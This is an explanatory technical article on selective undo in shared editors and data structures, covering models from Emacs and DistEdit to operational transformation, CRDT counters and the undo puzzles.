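# Selective undo on shared systems: reversing one actor's change after others have acted

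## What does undo mean when several actors change the same thing?

Undo reverses an earlier change to a document, a database record or other stored data. For one person working alone, it nearly always reverses the latest change, then the one before it, and so on. Selective undo reverses one chosen earlier change and keeps later changes. Most research on selective undo concerns editors in which several people work on one document, because the latest change there is often someone else's.

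Take two colleagues, Ann and Bob, who share a project plan. Ann writes a heading (A1). Bob adds a paragraph on the budget (B1). Ann deletes a sentence from the introduction (A2). Bob then corrects a figure in his budget (B2) and adds a list of dates at the end (B3). The record of their work reads:

A1 B1 A2 B2 B3

Ann now regrets the deletion and wants to undo A2 without changing anything else. The sequence comes from *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994) by Prakash and Knister, who built undo into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors. In their version, the B actions may come from several people. They point out that Ann may not even know about B2 and B3.

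In the example, Ann, Bob or both could be AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Agents write to the same files, documents and business records as people and other agents do. The word "actor" covers both people and agents.

An operation is one recorded change to the shared state, such as inserting a character or setting a field. The history list contains all the operations so far, in order, and running them from left to right on the original document produces the current one. The inverse of an operation cancels it when run immediately afterwards. The inverse of A2 is written A2⁻¹.

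Some inverses need stored data. A program can cancel an insertion if it knows where the new text sits and how long it is, but to cancel a deletion it also needs the deleted text. Prakash and Knister give the example of DelChar(10), which deletes the character at position 10. The command doesn't include the deleted character, so the history list might hold DelChar(10, c) instead, where c is that character. Similarly, reversing a change to a field, such as "set the price to 40", requires a record of the old value.

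In *Reflections on Undo* (1996), Mancini, Dix and Levialdi give a short proof that a program cannot do without such a record and treat undo as an ordinary command. Suppose that undo exactly cancelled every command, including itself, so that two undos in a row did nothing. From some state, command *a* leads to one result and command *b* to another, and a single undo returns either result to the starting state. A second undo must then restore *a*'s result in the first case and *b*'s in the second. But the second undo starts from the same state in both cases, so the two results must be identical. Since *a* and *b* could be any commands, the system can have at most two states. Real editors avoid this limit because their state includes a hidden record as well as the visible text. Undo acts on that record and changes it while restoring the text, and the models below differ mainly in what they do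 with the record.

### Four single-user models on Ann and Bob's list

In *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor*, Yu (2016) attributes the ease of undo in single-user editors to its unambiguous effect, which leaves the user nothing to choose. Ann has a choice to make, but single-user models mostly give her no way to express it.

Early editors such as Bravo, written for the Xerox Alto computer, offered single-step undo, which reverses only the last operation. In the list above, it removes B3. A second undo usually restores B3 instead of undoing B2, so the user can't undo A2.

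Linear undo keeps a pointer into the list and moves it back one operation at a time. Ann can now reach A2, but only by undoing Bob's later work first. Her first undo removes B3, her second B2 and her third A2, which leaves the plan at A1 B1. Redo doesn't help, because it restores operations in their original order and so must put A2 back before B2. If she types something new instead, most applications discard the operations she has just undone, as Myers, Lai and colleagues describe in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), so Bob's corrected figure and list of dates are lost too. A few older systems, including Interlisp, kept those operations available for redo even after new work, but A2 would still be the next one to come back.

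Vitter (1984) added a skip command to undo and redo in *US&R*, which is named for the three commands. To remove only A2, Ann undoes B3, B2 and A2, skips A2, and redoes B2 and B3, which leaves A1 B1 B2 B3. Vitter organises the history as a tree, so a new operation in the middle of a recovery starts a new branch and the old sequence is kept on its own branch. When a skip or redo could mean more than one thing, the package lists the possible meanings for the user to choose from.

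Prakash and Knister see two drawbacks to using this method in a group. First, Bob watches his figure and his dates vanish and return for no reason that he can see. Second, and worse, B2 may not give the same result when it runs without A2 before it. A corrected figure in another paragraph will survive the replay. But if B2 had been a new sentence that Bob wrote to bridge the gap left by Ann's deletion, it would be unclear what should happen to it once the old sentence was back. Myers and colleagues also object that the user has to understand the structure of the history and take many steps to remove one operation.

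The text editor Emacs uses history undo. Each undo adds an inverse to the end of the list, as if it were an ordinary edit. Three undos from Ann produce:

A1 B1 A2 B2 B3 B3⁻¹ B2⁻¹ A2⁻¹

No entry leaves the list, so a user can undo an undo. According to GNU's manual page *Undo*, any other command, even a cursor movement, ends a run of undos, and the next undo starts reversing them. This model lets a user return to any previous state, and because it never skips an operation, there is no need to check whether one operation depended on another. Prakash and Knister used it as the starting point for their own model.

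That is also why it cannot help Ann. Her next undos would bring back A2, then B2, then B3, and she would be where she began. The plan she wants, with B2 and B3 but not A2, has never existed. Single-step, linear and history undo all return the document to states it has already been in. Mancini and colleagues give a weak definition of undo as a function that lets the user reach some past state, and they set selective undo aside as a further complication. By that definition, Ann is not asking for undo, because the state she wants is a new combination of old operations.

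In Emacs, Ann can mark the introduction as the active region. Undo then reverses the latest change inside it, which is A2, and leaves Bob's paragraphs alone. GNU calls undo within a region "selective undo", though researchers use the term more broadly. If Bob has edited the introduction after Ann, undo reverses his change instead, because it is now the latest one there.

### Selective, global and local undo

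In Prakash and Knister's scheme each operation carries tags, such as its author and its time, and a user can pick an operation by any of them. The program then cancels it without undoing and redoing the rest. As in Emacs, the cancelling operation goes at the end:

A1 B1 A2 B2 B3 A2⁻¹

The last entry may need adjusting before it can run, because B2 or B3 may have moved the place where the sentence belongs. The scheme also assumes that A2 and the later operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order once positions are adjusted as needed.

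Myers and colleagues call this the inverse model and contrast it with a script model, which removes the chosen operation from the list and performs all the later ones as if it had never happened. For Ann's deletion, with Bob at work elsewhere on the page, the two models give the same plan. They can differ when a later operation used the earlier one. In a drawing program, if the command that created a circle is removed from the script, a later command to enlarge the circle has nothing to act on.

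Global undo removes the last operation by anyone, which is B3 here, whoever asks. Local undo removes the last operation by the person who asks, which is A2 for Ann and B3 for Bob. Local undo is therefore a form of selective undo that chooses the operation by its author, and it matches linear undo only if nobody else has acted since that operation. Myers and Kosbie (1996) observe in *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects* that storing a user ID with each command is enough to distinguish "Undo my last action" from "Undo the last action".

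Global undo is the simpler of the two to build, but it surprises people. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) illustrates this with two black rectangles on a shared slide deck. User A turns the upper one red, user B turns the lower one green, and A presses undo. The lower rectangle turns black again because B's change was the most recent. If A can see only the upper one, she sees nothing happen, while B loses a change for no obvious reason. The more people are editing, the more often the last operation will be someone else's.

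Timing can also make undo reverse the wrong change. In *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model* (1995), Choudhary and Dewan describe a shared budget in which one user decides to undo an accidental change to the total field. Before he does, a colleague selects another field and hides it. His undo would now bring back the hidden field and leave the wrong total in place. Their system lets him mark the command he wants to undo. It then undoes everything back to that command, skips it and redoes the rest, much as Vitter's package would. However, it does not try to detect conflicts, which are pairs of operations whose order affects the result.

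Berlage made the argument for selective undo in graphical programs in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994). He observed that linear undo cannot remove a single command without removing all the commands that follow it. He objected that earlier attempts to overcome this limit ignored a problem peculiar to graphical interfaces, which is that an old action may have no sensible interpretation in a different state. He proposed leaving the history unchanged and copying the command, reversed, into the current state "if that is meaningful". The mechanism uses only the command and the current state, which Berlage argued was more natural for the user. It also does not depend on the application, so many programs could share one implementation and behave alike.

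Myers and Kosbie adopted this meaning of undo for Amulet, their toolkit for building interfaces. If a command turned an object from blue to yellow, selectively undoing the command makes the object blue, whatever colour it has by then. If the object no longer exists, the undo button typically goes grey. This took little programming, because each command already stored the old and new values. They did not yet know whether users would find the meaning clear, and left that question for later study.

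Berlage's rule is easy to predict for someone working alone, but with two people it can erase the other person's change. Suppose Ann turns a box from blue to yellow, and Bob then turns it red. If Ann undoes her change, the box turns blue and Bob's red disappears, though she may never have seen it. Local undo can also erase another person's change. In another of Stewen and Kleppmann's cases, A paints a black rectangle red, B paints it green, and A's undo returns it to black. Berlage's rule is simple because it ignores intervening changes, which on a shared drawing include other people's work. Prakash and Knister raised a related objection to a group-undo scheme that Berlage had proposed with Genau. They warned that running an inverse without regard to dependencies can have effects that users find hard to predict.

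### When the copies change at the same time

So far the five operations have had a single agreed order. In a live editor, Ann and Bob each have a copy of the plan. Each copy applies its owner's edits immediately and the other person's edits when they arrive, so Ann and Bob can be typing into slightly different documents.

Operational transformation (OT) deals with this by rewriting an operation so that it keeps its intended effect after other operations have changed the state. *Practical Intro to Operational Transformation* gives a minimal example, in which a document contains only the letter "x". One user inserts "a" before it. Another user, who has not yet received that edit, deletes the character at position 0, the "x". The first user's copy now reads "ax", so running the deletion unchanged there would remove the "a". OT changes the deletion to position 1 so that it removes the "x", as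 the second user intended. An old inverse in a history list has the same problem, because later edits may have shifted the text around its target, so many selective-undo algorithms build on OT.

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure whose copies converge without central coordination. One design for text gives every character a permanent identifier, and operations use these identifiers instead of positions to specify which character to insert after or hide. A deleted character stays in the structure as a hidden marker, or tombstone, because an operation that has not yet arrived may refer to it. Stewen and Kleppmann value CRDTs for software that works with the cloud but does not require it, so people can keep editing offline and merge their work later.

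Even when copies agree, it can be unclear what undo should do. Global undo requires everyone to accept the same order of operations, but with CRDTs that order can change later. Suppose timestamps set the order, and a user undoes every operation in her copy from some interval. A colleague's operation then arrives late, with a timestamp inside that interval. Stewen and Kleppmann consider it unclear how an algorithm should handle this without producing further unexpected states. Ann's copy includes her own operations as soon as she makes them, so she can identify her own last change even when the last change by anyone is not well defined.

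## When does undoing only one actor's change have a single right answer?

Prakash and Knister use a single circle to show how one request to undo can lead to different results. The circle has a radius of 6. Say that Ann doubles the radius to 12 and Bob then sets it to 4. Ann now asks to undo the doubling. A program could respond in at least four ways:

| What the program does | Radius afterwards |
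|---|---|
| Runs the inverse of the doubling, which halves the current radius | 2 |
| Acts as if the doubling had never happened, so Bob's command takes the circle from 6 to 4 | 4 |
| Restores the circle to its state before the doubling | 6 |
| Refuses, because Bob has since changed the same circle | 4 |

A radius of 2 is hard to defend. The circle has never been that size, and Prakash and Knister expect that users would struggle to understand it. The result also depends on how the programmer wrote the inverse. In Prakash and Knister's model of a graphics editor, each change of radius stores the old value, so the inverse of Ann's change sets the radius to 6, not 2. Ann can't tell from the screen which kind of inverse she will get.

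Restoring the circle to 6 gives Ann back the size she started with. Stewen and Kleppmann favour this behaviour for a register, a variable that holds one value, such as a colour. They want to assume only that users know about their own changes, and Ann may never have seen Bob's 4. The drawback is that Bob's 4 disappears, like the green in their painted rectangle example.

The two results of 4 look the same until Bob undoes his own change. If the program treated the doubling as though it never happened, Bob's undo returns the circle to 6. If the program refused Ann's request, the doubling still stands and Bob's undo returns the circle to 12.

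Bare inverses also cause a problem when both changes must be undone, because the result depends on the order. The inverse of Bob's change is "set the radius to 12", because the radius was 12 when he made it. If Bob undoes his change first, the radius returns to 12, and Ann's undo then halves it to the original 6. If Ann goes first, her undo halves the radius from 4 to 2, and Bob's then sets it to 12, which is twice the original radius even though both changes have been undone.

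### As if the change had never happened

Prakash and Knister settle on a counterfactual definition. Undoing an operation A should put the document in the state it would have reached if every operation except A had happened. If users undo several operations, the document should look as if only the remaining ones had run. The order of the undos then doesn't matter, because the result depends only on which operations remain, so undoing both changes to the circle gives 6 in either order.

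The phrase "all the other operations" needs careful definition. Suppose Ann inserts an eight-letter word at the top of a page, and Bob then inserts a comma at position 40. Without Ann's word, the same comma would belong at position 32. Prakash and Knister therefore replace Bob's recorded operation, B, with B′, the operation that the system would have executed if Ann's insertion, A, had not come first. Mancini and colleagues make the same point about a history *a b c*. Removing *b* usually leaves *a ĉ*, where *ĉ* is not quite the same command as *c*, because the meaning of a command often depends on earlier ones.

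This counterfactual covers only the program's operations, not whether Bob would have decided differently if he hadn't seen Ann's change.

### When two operations can change places

*Giving undo attention* (Abowd and Dix, 1992) combines a formal model of undo in a shared editor with an analysis of how users understand it. The model gives a condition under which local undo has a clear meaning. In the notation used here, doit(*a*, *s*) is the state that results from running operation *a* in state *s*, and *s*₀ is the starting state. Ann runs *a* and Bob then runs *b*, so the current state is doit(*b*, doit(*a*, *s*₀)). If Ann now undoes *a*, the result under the counterfactual definition should be doit(*b*, *s*₀), the state with only Bob's operation.

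Now suppose that the two operations give the same result in either order:

doit(*a*, doit(*b*, *s*₀)) = doit(*b*, doit(*a*, *s*₀))

The current state is then the same as if Bob had gone first and Ann second. In that imagined history, Ann's operation is the latest, so ordinary undo can remove it, leaving doit(*b*, *s*₀). In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix describes this method as rewriting history and then using global undo.

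If Bob had tripled the circle's radius instead of setting it to 4, the condition would hold. Doubling and then tripling takes the radius from 6 to 12 to 36, while tripling first takes it from 6 to 18 to 36. Ann's undo should therefore give 18, which a program can get by halving 36. Restoring the stored old value of 6 would be wrong, because with Bob's change moved first, the radius was 18 just before Ann doubled it. A program that restores stored values has to update them when it reorders the changes.

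The original pair fails the condition because doubling the radius and then setting it to 4 gives 4, but setting it to 4 and then doubling it gives 8.

Dix adds that the two operations need to commute only in the state where the users started, not in every state. A program that allows undo only when the operations always commute is safe, but it will reject some requests that it could have met. For example, two commands that set the colour of one box generally conflict, but they commute when both set it to blue. If Ann and Bob both did that to a black box, Ann's undo should leave it blue, since Bob's command alone would have made it blue.

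### The same operation in a different place

Text seems to break the condition almost everywhere, because an insertion moves everything after it. Dix gives an example with two users, Alison and Brian, and a sentence with two gaps:

Alison is &nbsp;and Brian is .

Alison's operation *a* inserts "beautiful" after character 24, which fills the second gap. Brian's operation *b* then inserts "adorable" after character 10, and the sentence reads "Alison is adorable and Brian is beautiful." Running exactly the same two commands in the opposite order gives:

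Alison is adorable and Bbeautifulrian is .

Strictly speaking, then, the operations do not commute. But if the two insertions were made in the other order, Alison would still expect "beautiful" to go into the same gap. That gap would now come after character 32, because "adorable" has eight letters. If *a* is rewritten as *a*′, an insertion after character 32, both orders give the sentence that the users wanted.

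Undo needs the correction too. If Alison undoes her word and the program deletes nine characters after position 24, it removes "rian is b" and leaves "Alison is adorable and Beautiful." The program has to delete nine characters after position 32 instead.

Dix concludes that the commutation condition, as he and Abowd had first written it, was flawed. Brian issued *b* in a document that already contained Alison's word, so running *b* in the document as it was before that word is already a change of context. The same goes for moving *a* to the end. In place of *a b* = *b a*, he writes:

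*a b* = *b*′ *a*′

Here *b*′ is Brian's operation translated back to run first, and *a*′ is Alison's translated forward to run second. Both sides must lead to the same state. To undo *a*, the program runs the inverse of *a*′, which leaves only the effect of *b*′ in the document. If more operations follow *a*, the program translates *a* past each one in turn.

### Why the description of an action matters

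Dix explains that rewriting an operation can make it commute when it did not before, because one action has many correct descriptions. For example, a user clicks the mouse at a certain point on the screen. That click presses the "delete" button, which deletes the selected text, which removes characters 573 to 597. The user may think of this as getting rid of something pasted by mistake. These descriptions all fit at the moment of the click, but someone may later move the window, select different text or type a line above character 573, and each of these changes makes a different description wrong.

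Ann drags the circle's edge until the radius goes from 6 to 12, and Bob then drags it from 12 to 36. The result of undoing Ann's change depends on how the program records these same movements. If it records "double" and "triple", the operations commute and undoing Ann's change gives 18. If it records "set to 12" and "set to 36", the operations conflict, and the counterfactual answer is 36 because Bob's command would have produced 36 from any starting size.

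Describing a change without using positions helps only up to a point. In a database, the command "change the salary of employee 573 to £17,000" does not depend on where the record is. But Dix notes that an earlier command might have changed somebody's employee number from 235 to 573. If the salary change were moved ahead of that command, it would have to refer to employee 235.

The best description is arguably the one the user has in mind. However, Dix cites evidence that users and designers differ on what undo will reverse, at least on how much counts as one action. Users also differ among themselves, so he finds no gold standard to program against.

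### Where no translation exists

Some pairs of operations have no sensible translation. For instance, Bob cannot resize a circle before Ann creates it. If Ann inserts a letter and Bob deletes it, removing her insertion from the history leaves him with nothing to delete. Dix considers turning both operations into ones that do nothing and calls this the only reasonable translation, but he would rather leave the case undefined. For undo in general, he thinks a program should probably report such conflicts instead of guessing.

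The doubled circle is less clear-cut. The counterfactual state exists, because without Ann's doubling, Bob would have changed the radius from 6 to 4. A translation of sorts exists too. If *b*′ is "set the radius to 4" and *a*′ does nothing, both orders end at 4. But Prakash and Knister also require that a program can swap a translated pair back and recover the original operations. A program given "set to 4" followed by "do nothing" cannot tell that Ann doubled the circle. They therefore treat any two operations on the same circle as a conflict, so Ann cannot undo the doubling until Bob's change is gone, even though their own definition gives an answer.

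Designers can also disagree about whether the same two edits conflict. Suppose Ann types a letter and Bob types another straight after it. Dix has a translation for this case, so Ann can remove her letter and leave Bob's. In Prakash and Knister's text editor, the two insertions conflict. Prakash and Knister assume that people see an insertion as changing which characters are next to each other, so any two edits to neighbouring characters depend on each other. Both choices are mathematically sound, but they rest on different guesses about what users take an edit to be.

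The mathematics alone also doesn't determine the right translation. Dix shows that every pair of operations satisfies *a b* = *b*′ *a*′ if *b*′ means "run *a*, then *b*" and *a*′ means "do nothing". Under that translation, undoing Ann's change would never have any effect. He calls such translations silly and excludes them by requiring each translated operation to have the same effect as the original, except where the two operations touch the same material. This *a*′ fails because it does nothing even in parts of the document that Bob left alone.

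Prakash and Knister face the same difficulty. They list five properties that a reordering of two operations should have, and a designer can formally check all but one: that B′ is what the system would have executed without A. This property makes the result a counterfactual, and in their text editor they have to assume it.

### Data in which every change can be removed

Concurrent operations on a CRDT commute by design, but Dolan (2020) proved in *The Only Undoable CRDTs are Counters* that a CRDT can support full undo only if it is, in effect, a list of counters.

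The counter itself is the ideal case. If Ann adds 3 to a shared total and Bob adds 5, subtracting 3 leaves Bob's 5, however many other people have added or subtracted in the meantime. Dolan asked which other structures behave as well. He assumed that a structure has finitely many basic operations and imposed two conditions:

- **Commutativity:** if two operations can each run in some state, then they can run one after the other in either order, with the same result.
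- **Undoability:** if an operation can run in some state, then some sequence of operations leads from the result back to exactly that state.

He proved that every structure that meets both conditions is equivalent to a tuple (a fixed list) of independent counters. Each counter either runs over all the integers or wraps around like the hours on a clock. Two structures are equivalent if their states match one to one and each can reproduce the other's operations.

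The proof starts from the premise that if an action can run once, it can run twice, since two people might each perform it on their own copies before the copies merge. Suppose that action *a* runs in state *s*, and that action *u* undoes it. Since undoing is also an action, it must be possible to run *u* twice after *a*. The first *u* returns the structure to *s*, so the second *u* runs in the state from before anyone performed *a*, which is why Dolan says that actions "can be undone before they are performed".

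It follows that every action has an inverse that is always available, and that all actions commute, so the actions form an abelian group. The group is built from finitely many basic operations, so by a classical theorem it splits into independent parts. Each part is either the integers under addition or the integers modulo some number *n*, and those are the two kinds of counter.

A shared list that lets users undo every change can fail to show an item someone has just added. In one design, the PN-Set, the program counts how many times people have added an item, subtracts how many times they have removed it, and lists the item if the total is above zero. Additions and removals cancel out, so users can undo any of them. But suppose a shopping list contains milk, with a total of 1, and two people who are both offline remove it. When their copies merge, the total is −1. The next person to add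 milk brings the total to 0, so milk still doesn't appear on the list.

The T-Set avoids negative numbers by letting each counter take only the values 0 and 1. Adding and removing then become the same operation, which switches the item between present and absent. If two people add milk at the same moment, their additions cancel out.

The OR-Set keeps the ordinary meaning of adding and removing, but it doesn't provide exact undo. Each addition gets its own identifier, and a removal covers only the identifiers that the user's copy has received. Suppose Ann removes milk from a shared list and then adds it back to undo the removal, while Bob, offline, removes it too. His removal covers the original entry but not Ann's new one, so milk is on the list after the merge. If Ann had done nothing, Bob's removal would have taken it off, so her undo doesn't meet the counterfactual definition.

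The same trade-off appears in text editing. Dolan mentions Logoot-Undo, a CRDT for shared text that counts how often users have undone each operation. Users can reach a state where an operation has happened −1 times, and someone then has to redo it to get back to an empty document.

The theorem also rules out limits that many real records need. Every operation must be available in every state, so an undoable CRDT cannot hold a count that must never fall below zero, such as the number of seats left on a flight. Dolan gives designers three options: use only counters, accept that users cannot fully undo some operations, or use something other than a CRDT.

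### Undoing an undo

Undoability in Dolan's sense requires the structure to return to exactly its old state. Stewen and Kleppmann's register does not meet this condition. When Ann presses undo, the program adds a new operation to the history, with a pointer to the operation she is undoing. To find the current value, the program follows the pointer and takes the value from just before that operation. A redo adds one more entry, which points to the undo. The register is still useful to people because undo restores the colour on the screen, even though the history keeps growing.

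The two-state limit that Mancini and colleagues proved also concerns the full state, including the record. They split its premise, that undo exactly reverses every command and also itself, into two conditions. The first is that a command followed by undo has no net effect. A system can satisfy this exactly, but only by keeping no record of the command, so it cannot offer redo. The second is that two undos in a row have no net effect. The text editor vi satisfies this, apart from small differences in the display, because its undo switches between two versions. It fails the first condition because the record after a command and an undo differs from the record before them.

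Dix (1991), in *PIEs*, had reached a related result for single-user systems. Suppose every sequence of commands has another sequence that cancels it completely, whatever the user did before and does afterwards. The commands then form a group, in which two different commands cannot share an inverse. Each command would therefore need a different undo, and Dix remarked that knowing a way back exists is little comfort if it is hard to remember. A single undo button avoids this by relying on the stored record.

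In Dolan's group, unlike this one, all actions commute. Commands can be cancelled in fairly rich systems if one person acts at a time and is willing to use many different undos. When several people act at once on copies that must converge, only counters allow this.

### One answer, several or none

When Ann and Bob change different shapes, or paragraphs some way apart, undoing Ann's change has one right answer. A program can run the translated inverse, act as if Ann's change had never happened, or restore her shape. All three give the same drawing, and the program has no reason to refuse. How often undo has one right answer depends partly on how finely the designer divides the document. Dix treats the colour and position of a shape as separate attributes, so if Ann recolours a circle and Bob moves it, she can still undo the colour. She could not do so if the system treated any two operations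 on the same circle as a conflict.

When Ann and Bob have both changed the same attribute, as with the radius, undoing Ann's change has several defensible results. A radius of 4 keeps Bob's change, and a radius of 6 restores the size from before Ann's. The designers of an editor that lets people undo any operation at any time have to choose between these results in advance.

In other cases the counterfactual has no answer, because Bob's operation makes no sense without Ann's. For example, if Ann draws a circle and Bob resizes it, undoing Ann's change leaves Bob's resize with nothing to act on. A program can still delete the circle along with Bob's work on it, but that choice doesn't follow from the definition.

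Dix later summarized this work in *Undo and History*, writing that formal analysis of multi-user undo confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain". Abowd and Dix came to see undo as a user's intention that the system should support, rather than a command to implement. This led them to the principle, reported by Prakash and Knister, that a system should not block an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing. Prakash and Knister's own experience with DistEdit supported it. Ann can select the circle and type in a radius of 6, so by this principle the program should not refuse her request, but she still has to say whether she wants 4 or 6.

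## How do collaborative editors compute a selective undo?

Collaborative editors have three main ways to undo one operation and keep the later ones. A program can move the operation to the end of the history list and reverse it there. It can create the inverse at the operation's original place in the list and adjust that inverse for the later operations. Or it can leave the operation in the data and store a number with it that determines whether the operation is currently in effect.

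### Moving the operation to the end of the list

Prakash and Knister turned the commutation condition into an algorithm for DistEdit. The developer of each application supplies three functions:

- **Conflict(A, B)** is true if A and B, run one after the other, cannot change places.
- **Transpose(A, B)** returns B′ and A′, which together have the same effect in the opposite order. It is undefined if A and B conflict.
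- **Inverse(A)** returns A⁻¹.

Suppose a document contains "abcd", with positions counted from 1. Ann inserts "x" at position 4, which gives "abcxd". Bob then inserts "y" at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". The inverse of Ann's insertion as recorded would delete the character at position 4, which is now "c", because Bob's insertion moved "x" to position 5. So the program transposes the two insertions, rewriting them as if Bob had first inserted "y" at position 1 and Ann had then inserted "x" at position 5. Ann's insertion is now the last operation, and its inverse deletes the character at position 5, leaving "yabcd".

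For a longer list, the program repeats this step. To undo A in the list A B C, it transposes A with B to get B′ A′ C, then A′ with C to get B′ C′ A″, and runs the inverse of A″. It reorders only a temporary copy of the history list, then adds the inverse to the end of the real one.

If A meets a conflicting operation on the way, the program refuses the undo unless that operation has already been undone. Suppose A conflicts with B, but Bob has already undone B, so the list is A B C B′⁻¹. B no longer affects the document, so it should not stop Ann from undoing A. The program therefore stores a pointer from each undone operation to its undo. When A meets B in the temporary copy, the program shifts B to the right until it is next to its undo, deletes the pair and carries on. If an operation between them conflicts with B, someone must have undone it too, or Bob could not have undone B. The program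 removes that operation and its undo first.

Prakash and Knister prove that the result always meets their counterfactual definition of undo if the three functions have the required properties. The pointers also prevent anyone from undoing the same operation twice by accident. An editor can discard the oldest part of the history to save memory, and users can still undo any operation that remains.

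The time needed depends on *n*, the number of operations after the one to be undone. In the worst case it grows with *n*², because the program may have to move many undone operations past many others to pair them up. If transposition is pure, meaning that operations change places without adjustment, the program can delete all the pairs in a single pass and the time grows only with *n*. Drawing programs can often make transposition pure by using absolute coordinates, but most text editors refer to positions, which shift. Prakash and Knister noticed occasional delays in an Emacs-style editor built on DistEdit, and found a shortcut that takes constant time when one person works alone and undoes the latest operations in turn.

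### Why DistEdit refused to restore deleted text

DistEdit's first rules treated operations on neighbouring characters as conflicting, which caused users a more serious problem than speed. If Ann deleted a run of characters one at a time and Bob then typed just after the gap, Ann could not restore the last character she had deleted. She could not restore the earlier ones either, because each deletion conflicted with the next. Most users saw no reason for the refusal, since they only wanted their text back. It also happened to people working alone: someone who deleted a paragraph, typed at the start of the next one and then asked to undo changes in the first region could not recover any of the text.

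Prakash and Knister first tried letting neighbouring deletions be reordered, while a deletion and a neighbouring insertion still conflicted. This broke even ordinary undo. For example, if a user deletes "b" and then "c" from "abcd" and undoes the second deletion, the program reinserts "c". It then cannot undo the first deletion, because it cannot move that deletion past the reinsertion.

They then removed the remaining conflicts between neighbours. After both deletions, "b" and "c" belong at the same position, between "a" and "d", so the program needs a rule for which goes first. Under one rule, a user who restored "c" and then "b" got "acbd". The opposite rule fixed that case but gave "acbd" when the user restored "b" and then "c". Each rule kept the document correct when the program swapped a single pair of operations, but broke one of the other required properties, so the proof no longer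 applied.

Prakash and Knister fixed this by storing, along with the position of every insertion and deletion, a locator that marks a unique point in the text. Locators have a fixed order, even when two lie between the same two characters, and an operation shares its locator with its inverse. If "b" and "c" are deleted from "abcd", the locator for "b" still comes before the one for "c", so the program rebuilds "abcd" whichever letter the user restores first.

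Locators removed most conflicts in text, but if Ann inserts a string and Bob changes it, her insertion still conflicts with his edit. DistEdit reports the conflict to her, skips the operation and lets her go on to the next older one. Prakash and Knister found this acceptable in practice, since people in a group editor often work on different parts of a document. Their evidence was preliminary experience with their own tool, and they called for more systematic studies of how to present conflicts.

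A command can also consist of many operations. Indenting a paragraph, for example, may insert a space on every line. If some of these insertions conflict with later edits, DistEdit undoes the rest, on the assumption that users prefer a partial undo to none. This may leave the paragraph half indented. Prakash and Knister left open whether an all-or-nothing undo would be better.

### Undo as a concurrent inverse

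Operational transformation can avoid refusals. In a live editor, both users have already made their edits by the time the program detects that they touch the same text. It is then too late to refuse, so the developer must define a transformation for every pair of concurrent operations. Two operations are concurrent if each user made theirs before receiving the other's.

In *Undo as concurrent inverse in group editors*, Sun (2002) used these transformations for undo. The program treats the inverse as if someone had issued it immediately after the target operation, before seeing any later operations. This makes the inverse concurrent with all the later operations, so the program transforms it against each of them in turn.

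In the "abcd" example, Ann's insertion of "x" produced "abcxd", so its inverse deletes position 4. Transforming this deletion against Bob's insertion of "y" moves it to position 5. Sun's method follows this order, inverting first and then adjusting. DistEdit adjusts the original insertion and then inverts it, which gives the same result.

The two methods differ when edits overlap. If Ann inserts a letter and Bob deletes it, DistEdit reports a conflict when Ann tries to undo her insertion. With a concurrent inverse, Ann's undo would delete a letter that Bob has already deleted, so the transformation can turn it into an operation that does nothing. Sun claimed that his method could undo any operation at any time and that no earlier group editor could. An earlier system, adOPTed, let users undo only their own operations, starting with the latest. Sun built his method into REDUCE, a web-based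 group text editor, and argued that it would work for any shared document made of objects in a linear order.

### The undo puzzles

Transformations that work for ordinary editing can still give wrong results for undo. Researchers call the known cases undo puzzles. *Concurrent Undo Operations in Collaborative Environments Using Operational Transformation* (Ferrié, Vidot and Cart, 2004) traces them to two missing conditions, C3 and C4. Two earlier conditions, C1 and C2, apply to ordinary editing. C1 requires that two concurrent operations lead to the same document in either order. C2 requires that transforming a third operation against both gives the same operation in either order.

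The simplest puzzle starts with a document that contains only "b". Ann deletes the "b". Before receiving her deletion, Bob types "a" after the "b". After the copies exchange operations, both contain "a". If Ann then undoes her deletion, the document should read "ba", because Bob typed his letter after the "b".

Bob's insertion reached Ann's copy after she had deleted the "b", so the program moved the insertion from position 2 to position 1. The inverse of Ann's deletion also inserts "b" at position 1. Ferrié and colleagues' example breaks such ties with an arbitrary rule based on alphabetical order, which puts "a" first and produces "ab".

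In Bob's copy, his insertion came first and Ann's deletion came last. A program computing the undo there would run the inverse of the deletion directly, which inserts "b" at position 1 and gives the correct "ba". Condition C4 requires these two calculations to agree. Inverting an operation and then transforming the inverse must give the same result as transforming the operation and then inverting it.

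If Ann's copy sends its finished undo to Bob's, both copies will contain "ab", with Bob's letter on the wrong side of Ann's. A test that only compared the copies would miss the error.

C3 covers the case where Ann both deletes and restores the "b" before Bob's insertion arrives. The program transforms Bob's insertion against the deletion, which moves it from position 2 to position 1. It then transforms the insertion against the restored "b", which is also at position 1, and the tie rule again puts "a" first. Ann's two operations cancelled out, so they should not have moved Bob's letter. C3 requires an operation and its undo, taken together, to leave the transformation of other operations unchanged.

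Other researchers call these conditions inverse properties. IP2 corresponds to C3, and IP3 to C4. IP1 requires only that an operation followed immediately by its inverse has no effect, so it concerns the choice of inverse and not the transformation.

The copies can also end up different. *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns* (Cherif and Imine, 2015) gives the example of a shared switch that starts at 0. One user turns it up while another turns it down, and the transformation gives "up" priority, so both copies show 1. When the first user undoes "up", one copy stays at 1 and the other goes to 0. The transformation satisfies C1 and C2 but not IP3. The example is somewhat artificial, because the inverses fail too. Turning down a switch that is already at 0 does nothing, so turning it up afterwards changes the state to 1 instead of leaving it at 0.

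### Repairing the concurrent inverse

C4 is hard for a developer to check because any number of operations may separate the target from its undo. Ferrié and colleagues replaced the plain inverse with an operation, undo(A), that keeps a reference to A. Their general formulas for transforming undo(A) reuse the functions the developer has already written for ordinary editing and satisfy C3 and C4 automatically.

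When Ann undoes her deletion of "b", the program first works out where Bob's insertion belonged before the deletion, which was position 2. It then transforms the deletion against that insertion, which leaves the deletion at position 1. Finally, it inverts the deletion, inserting "b" at position 1 to give "ba". As in DistEdit, the program adjusts the deletion before inverting it.

Ferrié and colleagues also found a fault in ANYUNDO, an algorithm Sun published in 2000. Its undo operations carried no timestamp, so a program could not always distinguish a concurrent operation from a later one, and the copies could diverge. Sun corrected this in 2002, but the fix required extra steps that applied only to undo.

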